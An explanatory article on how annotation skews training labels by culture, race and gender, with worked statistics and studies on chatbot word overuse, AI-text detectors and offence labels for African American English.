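# Bias in human-labelled data for chatbots and medical AI: cultural, racial and gender skews from annotation

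## How training labels are made and how they become skewed

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching answers, called labels, to examples so that a computer program can learn from them. An annotator might mark a message as offensive or harmless, or a scan as cancer or no cancer. The annotator may be a crowd worker earning a few cents a task, a contractor or a hospital consultant. Training then uses thousands or millions of these labelled examples to adjust a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. This process does not check whether the labels are correct, so if annotators keep marking one community's harmless messages as offensive, a model that copies the mistake scores better in training than one that avoids it.

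A chatbot learns most of its language by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Developers then use labels to steer it towards replies that people like and away from replies they find harmful. A diagnostic system that reads X-rays, by contrast, usually learns what disease looks like from the labels. In both cases, when the annotators' errors or tastes vary with culture, race or gender, the trained system tends to reproduce the pattern.

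### From a question to a trained model

Offence labels are the simplest example. A company that wants a filter for offensive messages writes a question ("Is this message offensive?") and a page of instructions. A labelling platform shows each message to, say, five annotators, who each click yes or no. An aggregation rule, usually a majority vote, turns the five answers into one label. Engineers train a classifier on the labelled messages, choose a cut-off score, and set the chatbot to refuse any message that scores above it. In the training data, a message that three of the five annotators called offensive has the same label as one that all five called offensive.

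To make the labels that shape a chatbot's general manner, annotators compare two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. A collection of these choices is called preference data. The method relies on people being able to recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write one or devise a formula for one. Lambert's textbook on the technique, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual rating scales. One has five points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and the other has eight points and no tie. Developers using the eight-point scale still reduced the answers to a plain A or B before training.

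Developers then train the chatbot in two steps. First, they fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score r. In the standard formulation, the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and the developers adjust the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. Next, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If 68% of annotators prefer A, its fitted score is about 0.75 higher than B's, and the chatbot learns to write like A for everybody, including people who would prefer B, as the other 32% did.

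A preference label is also relative. Lambert points out that the preferred reply is often merely better than the other one shown. If both replies wrongly assume that the reader lives in the United States, the label can't record that error.

A diagnostic system that reads mammograms can be trained on several kinds of label. When a woman has a mammogram, a radiologist reads the image and writes a report. If the reading is suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample, called a biopsy, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. A developer who later gathers thousands of these images can use the radiologist's reading, a fresh reading by a panel, a yes or no that a person or software extracts from the report, or the biopsy result. The biopsy comes closest to the disease itself, so developers often use it as the reference standard, the test or judgement they treat as the truth about a patient.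 But biopsy results exist only for women whom somebody decided to biopsy. For the others, "no cancer" may mean little more than that nobody investigated further.

### Who does the labelling

For two decades researchers bought many of their labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny online tasks. Amazon permanently closed it on 30 September 2026 (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites company documentation for a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though how many were still active is unknown. It also cites a 2023 study in which researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Some supposedly human labels from those years were therefore probably produced by AI.

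Low-paid work through other firms continues. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers who do underpaid training and moderation work and have organised as the Data Labelers Association. Such work is also done for medical AI. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes autopsy reports, for which people must first sort and annotate the material.

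Much of the new money goes to specialists. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to grade AI output against detailed checklists, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them based in the United States. Advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By August 2026 the company was paying out more than US$4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as companies in the same trade. Hiring a lawyer to grade a legal brief should reduce mistakes about law, but it does not make a mostly US-based workforce more representative of the people who use the product.

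*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that project managers and paying clients, rather than annotators, often decide which values the labels should follow. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the developers of major models virtually stopped disclosing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, so outsiders can rarely check either group. AI models now also supply part of the preference data, and Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

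### Label bias, label noise and under-representation

Write 1 for "has the property" (the disease, the offence) and 0 for "does not". Labels are biased between groups A and B when

P(label = 1 | truth = 1, group A) ≠ P(label = 1 | truth = 1, group B).

The inequality means that a true positive is more likely to be labelled positive in one group than in the other. If doctors record a disease in 90 of every 100 men who have it and in 70 of every 100 women who have it, the labels' false negative rates (the share of true positives missed) are 10% for men and 30% for women. With "truth = 0" in place of "truth = 1", the inequality covers people or messages without the property and describes a difference in false positive rates, such as when annotators flag one community's harmless jokes more often than another's.

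Label noise is error that affects every group equally. If doctors missed 20 of every 100 cases among both men and women, the labels would be equally poor for both. Noise tends to matter less as data accumulate, since most similar cases still carry the right answer. Bias remains, because more examples from the same annotators only teach the model the skewed rate more exactly. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, cite earlier work showing that models tolerate noise fairly well but are affected by even modest levels of systematic error. Real data usually contain both. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which sets out a formal language for describing such mechanisms, gives the example of a loan dataset in which every recorded decision has some chance of being a random error, and deserving applicants from one group have a separate chance of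 being refused.

Under-representation is a different fault from label bias. The labels may be correct, but the data hold too few examples from one group for the model to learn that group well, so the remedy is to collect more. People often blame under-representation first when a system works badly for a minority. To compare the two faults, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, including a large American collection of chest X-rays. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group, and in others they kept the group but changed a share of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

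In the chest X-ray data, women were the disadvantaged group, and bias was measured as the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases that the model detected. With unaltered data, the gap was 0.01. Removing all women from the training set raised it to 0.06. Relabelling 20% of the women's positive cases as negative raised it to 0.09, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.48. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data than when it was included, although most of these differences were within the spread between repeated runs. Adding badly labelled examples from a neglected group may therefore not help that group.

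The experiment also suggests why. A model can apply a harsher rule to women only if it can, in effect, distinguish which images show women. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the group from the same inputs, and on the X-rays it scored 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the two datasets where this score fell below 0.7, even flipping all of the group's positive labels produced no statistically significant gap. In at least one of them, the model began to miss positives in both groups instead.

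The experiment flipped labels at random, but real annotators make mistakes on particular kinds of cases. It also treated the datasets' original labels as correct, which is a weak point in medical imaging research generally. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), which describes a similar simulation with breast-density labels, warns that the labels used to validate a model may be biased too.

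### When the truth itself is in dispute

The definitions above all include the word "truth", which causes little trouble for a biopsy. A tumour is either malignant or not, whatever the radiologist thought. A pathologist can misread a slide, but that is an error about a fact, and a second pathologist or a later operation may reveal it. But no physical test can settle whether a joke is offensive or which of two replies is kinder, because the answer depends partly on how people react, and that varies from person to person.

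Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from "human label variation", which is disagreement for legitimate reasons. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure error. Major public preference datasets nonetheless use one annotator per example or give a single label in place of several.

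When people dispute what counts as offensive, a difference between two groups of annotators does not by itself show that either is wrong. It may only reflect disagreement. The term "label bias" becomes usable once someone states whose judgement the label is supposed to record. If a filter exists to protect the people a message is aimed at, the correct label is the one those people would give, and a panel from elsewhere can be wrong by a measurable amount. If the filter is meant to reflect a whole country's opinion, a different panel will be wrong. Whose judgement to use cannot be settled with statistics, and a developer who doesn't decide is in practice using the opinion of whoever signed up to label the data.

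Many medical labels, such as the severity of a patient's arthritis or the exact edge of a skin lesion, depend partly on facts about the body and partly on conventions among doctors.

### Where the skew enters

Skew can begin with the wording of the question put to annotators. The same annotator may answer "Does this offend you?" and "Would this offend the person it addresses?" differently for the same message. A question can also replace the thing of interest with something easier to record, which gives a proxy label. Arrest records, for example, serve as a proxy for crime, but Ceccon and colleagues note that they also reflect policing that concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews the data against Black Americans. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives the example of annotators who record "engagement" by counting raised hands. The system will then miss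 pupils who follow closely but stay quiet. If quiet attention is more common among girls, or among children from some cultures, the result is label bias, even if every hand was counted correctly.

Labels also depend on what the annotator can see. An insult between friends looks different without the rest of the conversation. In preference data, Lambert lists a tendency to judge a reply by its opening and to favour long answers and flattery, and adds that nobody has studied the effect of small interface changes very well. When contrast is low in medical images, Parikh and colleagues explain, annotators often compensate by drawing outlines too tight or too loose, and contrast varies with skin tone and tissue density. The labels can therefore be biased even if no annotator is prejudiced. These outlines can then be used to plan surgery or radiotherapy.

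Two annotators may rank cases in much the same order but draw the line between "yes" and "no" in different places. In *BAIT* (2026), a test set for bias triggers in news articles, two annotators labelled the same 50 articles. One marked negativity bias in 24 of them and the other in 11. The mismatch did limited damage because both had read every article and could settle their differences afterwards. If each had labelled a different community's newspapers, one community's press would have looked about twice as negative as the other's.

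Some cases never reach an annotator. Patients who struggle to see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, and a patient with no recorded diagnosis often counts as healthy in a database. Similarly, when doctors are slower to suspect a disease in one group, they send fewer people from that group for the biopsy that could reveal it.

The remaining sources of skew are the choice of annotators and the rule for combining their answers, and the interaction between them is easy to underestimate.

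### A majority vote, worked through

Imagine a message that 20% of group A and 80% of group B find offensive. Group B supplies one annotator in five. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls the message offensive is

p = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Five annotators vote, and the label is "offensive" if at least three say so. The chance of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which for p = 0.32 comes to about 19%. Five annotators from group B alone would produce the label "offensive" about 94% of the time (p = 0.8), and five from group A alone about 6% of the time (p = 0.2). So a panel that includes group B in a perfectly respectable proportion gives an answer much closer to group A's.

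Hiring more annotators makes the skew worse. With 25 of them, in the same proportions, the chance of an "offensive" label falls to about 3%, because group B's judgement prevailed only through random variation between panels, and larger panels vary less. As long as p stays below one half, this chance approaches zero as the panel grows. Guaranteeing group B exactly one seat in every panel of five does not help either, since the chance is then about 15%, slightly lower than when seats are filled at random.

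Keeping each annotator's answer does help. A label of "32% offensive" shows that annotators disagreed, although the percentage still depends on who they were. If the dataset also records each annotator's group, a developer can work out group B's view and use it where group B is the one at risk. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing annotator-level answers, recruiting by quota and reweighting the results, all of which survey researchers have long done. This takes extra work, since a reliable figure for a small group requires answers from a fair number of its members.

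### Agreement between annotators

Dataset builders usually defend their labels by reporting how often the annotators agreed. Raw percentage agreement flatters them when one answer is rare, because two people who nearly always say "no" will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, is

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator answered at random at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *BAIT* contains a neat case. For one category, the bandwagon effect, the two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 articles, or 90%. But one had marked only three articles and the other four, so chance agreement was already 0.87, and kappa was a mere 0.23. They had in fact picked the same article just once.

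*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, covers those related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to larger panels of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also handles missing answers and ordered scales. James treats all of these as indicators of whether annotators answer consistently (reliability), not of how good the labels are.

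Annotators who share a blind spot will agree with one another, so a high agreement score can hide skew between groups. In the invented example, two random members of the mixed pool agree about the message 56% of the time, while two members of group A agree 68% of the time. A project manager could therefore raise the agreement score by dropping group B. Something similar can happen unintentionally, because a common form of quality control removes annotators who often disagree with the majority.

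*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using the same written instructions. Each panel was reliable by ordinary standards. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the panel's average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. But the two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from 0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities. An AI model that scored the same summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers, so how good a judge it appeared to be depended on which panel it was compared with.

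Narayanan does not claim to know why the panels diverged. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, so the panels differed in procedure as well as membership, and the data do not prove that the experts were right. The crowd's scores were not random, since they varied with the news article behind each summary, but they differed little between summarising programs. Anyone who had hired only the crowd would have seen a good reliability figure and had no reason to suspect that another panel would disagree.

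## Chatbot vocabulary and Nigerian English

Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and this is the mildest effect that people attribute to annotators. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and 14.38 times per million in those from early 2024. In abstracts they had ChatGPT-3.5 write, it appeared 183 times per million.

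In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted on X that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* describes the angry replies. Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian*, then suggested that chatbots' use of the word came from annotation, an explanation the software developer Willison (2024) shared on his blog. AI companies outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where many people write excellent English for low wages. If "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian business English, annotators there may have rewarded chatbots for using it. According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), some people came to accept a different explanation, that chatbots had picked up the Nigerian usage from their training text, which covers nearly the whole internet.

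Hern's theory was a guess, and there was little early evidence for it. The passage of Hern's article quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) mentions a Kenyan worker, Mophat Okinyi, but as a content moderator for ChatGPT, a different job from choosing between replies. Juzek and Ward found that the overused words were not especially common in any variety in the International Corpus of English, which holds about a million words for most national varieties. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. When an abstract opened with "delve", participants tended to prefer the other one. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with ChatGPT. If so, the test came too late to show what annotators liked in 2022.

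### Whether annotators prefer the words

Meta releases its Llama models in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a Chat or Instruct version, which is trained further, partly on annotators' preferences. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had both versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. Of the 814 words that were significantly more common in the Instruct text than in the base text, 813 were also more common there than in the abstracts' real second halves.

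The overuse therefore seems to arise after the base stage. But the further training also includes example dialogues and safety training, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment to see whether people actually prefer the words. They gave each word w a score,

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w),

where f_I and f_B are its frequencies in the Instruct and base text. This is the percentage increase divided by 1,000, so "nuanced" scores 8.3 and "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. Llama Instruct then wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and Juzek and Ward picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored far higher than the other (7.2 against 1.7 on average). They had first discarded every version containing "delve" or another notorious AI word, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself.

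To imitate the annotation workforce, the researchers recruited 400 people from countries of the Global South where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. Across the remaining 4,039 judgements, participants preferred the high-scoring version by 52.4% to 47.6%.

The evidence for even this slight preference is weaker than it looks. The main statistical test gave p < 0.01, but it treated all the judgements as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this, but its published result is that the preference differs significantly from zero, when an even split would be 50%. Its figures put the preference only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would not normally count as significant.

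A small preference could still matter, because training keeps pushing a chatbot towards whatever earns a higher reward. Under the standard formula for reward models, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1 points. But Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their participants' choices, and their result for "nuanced", the word that had increased most, fits the theory badly. When the high-scoring version contained that word, only 46.6% of judgements favoured it, against 54.5% in the other pairs.

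The bigger problem for the Nigerian theory is that the experiment had no comparison group from the United States, Britain or anywhere else outside the Global South. If Americans had made the same choices, American annotators would have pushed the chatbot the same way, and dialect would not be the cause. Juzek and Ward raise this possibility themselves. People skimming unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality wherever they live. Annotators also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived.

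### Llama before and after a platform left Nigeria

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked specifically for the influence of Nigerian annotators. In March 2024, Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from its annotation platform, Remotasks, as Gold reported. Mophat Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker, puts the number of closed African accounts in the thousands in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024). Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so Chooi reasoned that Nigerians had probably helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

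Chooi gave the base and chat versions of both models the same questions and counted bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words such as "it is", in their answers. The next step was to compare these counts with 8.9 million words of American English and 400,000 words of written Nigerian English, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If bigram i makes up a share P_i of one text and Q_i of another, and M_i is the average of the two shares, the distance is

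√(½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i/M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i/M_i)).

The distance is 0 when two texts have identical bigram shares and 1 when they have no bigram in common. The gap is a model's distance from the US corpus minus its distance from the Nigerian corpus, so a larger gap means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance from US corpus | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
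| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The further training widened the gap by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The difference-in-differences, 0.0049, is the estimated effect of the Nigerian annotators, provided that nothing else relevant changed between the two models.

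Llama 2's chat version was further from both corpora than its base version, but it had moved less far from the Nigerian one. Chooi describes this as a move towards Nigerian English, which is true only in a relative sense. Chooi reports no test of whether 0.0049 is more than chance variation.

The base models' figures are also odd. Before any preference training, both models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus than to the American one, and the gap was several times the size of the later shift. Yet American forms dominate the kind of text that such models learn from. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared American and British variants and found that the American ones were more common in all six of the large text collections it examined. The distances therefore probably reflect something besides dialect. Chooi acknowledges that the two corpora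 may differ in subject matter as well as style. The bigrams that stood out in the American corpus included "I was", "and then" and "do you", which suggest stories and conversation more than American dialect.

The finding on contractions is easier to interpret. Chooi ranked the bigrams that were both more typical of one national corpus and more strongly boosted in the matching chat model. The list for Nigerian English and Llama 2 included "it is" and "is not" and had no contractions, while the list for American English and Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi explains that Nigerians learn English mainly at school and that formal English is a mark of education there, but also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college said they used contractions in writing. Llama 3.1 did not become more formal, which suggests that chatbot training does not always produce formal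 prose.

But Meta may have selected its annotators for formal prose. According to *Llama 2* (2023), applicants had to pass a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with at least 90% on the first part. Annotators selected this way might avoid contractions whatever their nationality.

It is an inference that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi calls it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, because many AI companies did and Meta later bought 49% of the firm. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their chatbots, found no information in Meta's papers about the number of annotators or their backgrounds. Scale AI has confirmed that it supplied a large amount of training data for Llama 3.1, but did not say where the workers lived. The "after" model may also have been trained on Nigerian labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that in each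 round of training, Meta built its reward model from all the preference data it had at the time. That data could include labels from before March 2024.

Chooi found only 7 bigrams containing "delve" in the Llama 2 chat model's output and 12 in Llama 3.1's, out of more than 220,000 in each case. The models may have used the word even fewer times than that, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams. Chooi rightly draws no firm conclusion from such small counts, but they weigh against Hern's theory, since the later model used the word more.

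Evidence from spelling and vocabulary also suggests that annotators' dialects have limited influence. Nigerian schools have traditionally taught British conventions. Yet Nayeem and Rafiei found that in public datasets of preferences, rewards and safety judgements, 81% of the forms that differ between British and American English were American, and that chatbots also wrote American English by default. The study did not cover Meta's private datasets, and its comparison does not measure formality. Still, if both replies use American spelling, an annotator cannot make the chatbot's spelling more British by choosing between them.

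Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting more varied annotators or rebalancing the data after collection, but neither they nor Chooi tested these remedies. Excluding Nigerians would be a crude alternative, but Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable annotation platforms are now mostly closed to them anyway. Chatbots still have verbal habits, such as constantly correcting a statement for emphasis. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) analyses this habit and treats preference training as a plausible but unproven cause.

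### Irritation and false accusations

For most users, the harm is irritation and some sameness of style. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, Alex Reinhart and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Llama keep to one distinctive style, while people adapt theirs to the situation. The frequency of individual words changes between models. Juzek and Ward found that "delves" fell from 183 per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in those of its successor, GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049.

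Writers whose ordinary English resembles a chatbot's risk being falsely accused of using AI. Olang, a Kenyan writer, spent days on a proposal and was then asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Rather than blaming annotators, he argues that Kenyan schools drilled pupils in wide vocabulary and balanced sentences, and that chatbots picked up a similar style from two centuries of formal books.

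Readers who have memorised a list of suspicious words can make this mistake, and automatic detectors could too. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and treat predictable text as probably machine-written. If annotators had shaped a chatbot's style, their own writing might be more predictable to such a model, and Chooi warns that detectors could therefore flag it more often.

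The best-known evidence of detector bias concerns Chinese students rather than Nigerian writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) recounts how Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, against 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Annotators are an unlikely cause, because the Chinese students' essays had low perplexity even when measured with GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates preference-trained chatbots. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that false flags fell when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the Chinese students' essays, and rose when the Americans' vocabulary was simplified. By that logic, detectors might be less likely to wrongly flag a formal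 writer who likes "delve" than a plain one.

Later results are mixed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts of under 300 words. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose grammatical errors made their essays harder to predict. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so a writer's risk depends heavily on which program a university or employer uses.

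None of these studies singles out the English of Nigeria or Kenya. The closest is *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), which tested four detectors on more than 200,000 pairs of human and AI texts. Three of the detectors had clearly lower recall for Singaporean English and African American English than for standard American English. Basu and colleagues treat recall as the ability to recognise human writing. Their dataset contains no Nigerian or Kenyan English, and the false positive rate for writers of those varieties remains unknown.

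## African American English labelled as angry or offensive

Annotators who don't share a writer's dialect can misread the writer's mood. African American English has its own grammar, in which "He be working" means he usually works and "She tired" is a complete sentence. It also has its own conventions for teasing and swearing, so an outsider may mistake a friendly message for an angry one.

### GoEmotions and its raters in India

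*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The team, mostly at Google, used 82 raters, all native English speakers from India. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the three agreed on an emotion. The raters did not see the comment's author or the name of the forum.

Demszky and colleagues justified their choice of raters by citing earlier work in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that work concerned tone of voice, so it is weak evidence about how raters interpret written slang. The team also deliberately kept mildly vulgar comments as a source of negative emotion. In the finished dataset, the word most strongly associated with anger is "fuck". A model trained on these labels could easily learn to treat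 swearing as anger, even when it is affectionate.

Surge AI, which sells data labelling, had its own workers check the labels on 1,000 random comments and reported strong errors in 308. The original raters had marked "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. They also marked as anger a mock-indignant comment calling somebody "bae", a term of affection that spread from African American English. They made the opposite mistake with sarcasm, labelling "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love.

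The examples are convincing, but the count comes from a competitor advertising a better service. Its workers judged labels they knew were someone else's, and the company gave no error rate for its own labels. Its explanation, that Indian raters don't know American slang and politics, is plausible for "bae" but much less plausible for "These 2 are repulsive little kids", which the raters had marked as approval. Missing context must explain some of the other errors. One comment about a man's "traps" makes sense only to someone who knows it came from a bodybuilding forum, and most Americans would have missed it too.

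*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) checked the GoEmotions labels in a different way. GPT-4 was given 500 of the dataset's comments to label, chosen to include more of the rarer emotions. It declined to label 14 and matched the original labels exactly on only 48. For the other 438, American evaluators compared the two sets of labels without knowing which was which, and tended to prefer GPT-4's. This supports the suspicion that many of the original labels are poor, but it doesn't confirm the 30% figure, because a label can lose such a comparison without being wrong. The evaluators also preferred GPT-4's labels in other emotion datasets, so the result can't be attributed simply to the use of raters in India.

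Americans are not very good at this task either. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled their own posts with the GoEmotions categories. Other participants then tried to identify the same emotions. They were assessed by F1 score, which combines how many emotions they found with how many of their answers were right, and is 1 for a perfect result. Their score was only slightly higher when they shared the author's age group, gender and race (0.32) than when they differed on at least two of these (0.28).

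GoEmotions therefore has a serious labelling problem, and unfamiliar slang is one of several likely causes. Neither check covered African American English separately. The clearest evidence about that dialect comes from labels for offensive language.

### Dialect and offence labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers commonly used to train hate-speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled the 24,783 tweets in the smaller collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the 99,996 in the larger one as hateful, abusive, spam or none. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

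A correlation like this doesn't prove that the annotators were at fault. The smaller collection began with a search for about 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". Such a search can pick up harmless African American slang along with real abuse, and it misses ordinary tweets in the dialect that contain none of the terms. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. To check whether a single word was responsible, they recalculated the correlations without tweets containing either of two forms of a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Almost all the correlations held, except the one with "hateful" in the larger collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

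Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets from the same collection. They also ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets, with dialect estimated from the words and the user's location, and on tweets from survey participants who had stated their race.

| Test | Trained on the smaller collection ("offensive") | Trained on the larger collection ("abusive") |
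|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positive rate, White-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average predicted probability, African American English | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average predicted probability, White-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Average predicted probability, Black authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Average predicted probability, White authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

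The often-repeated finding that classifiers are up to twice as likely to flag Black users' tweets comes from comparing dialects. Comparing users by self-reported race gives a ratio of about 1.5. This lower ratio would be expected if the classifiers respond to dialect, since many Black Americans tweet in standard English much or all of the time.

The false positive rates may understate the problem because they are calculated against the crowd workers' labels. If the workers wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct. The skew is also not visible in overall accuracy. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because so many of the African American English tweets were labelled offensive that flagging them usually matched the label.

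The classifier trained on the larger collection made the opposite error more often with White-aligned English. It labelled as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

Other datasets show the same pattern. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets in 2019, and all five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. Commercial software did the same. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

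### Telling annotators about the dialect

To test how much the annotators' ignorance of dialect was responsible, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet, while 143 also saw its estimated dialect and 81 also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The researchers called this extra information "priming". About three-quarters of the workers were White.

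The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English. Workers could also answer "maybe".

| Extra information | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of priming significantly lowered ratings of offence to anyone, but only the information about race had a significant effect on ratings of offence to the workers themselves. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the tests suggest, because ordinary t-tests treat ratings as independent and one worker could rate many tweets. Still, a fall of twelve percentage points after adding a line of text suggests that much of the original labelling depended on what annotators assumed about the speaker.

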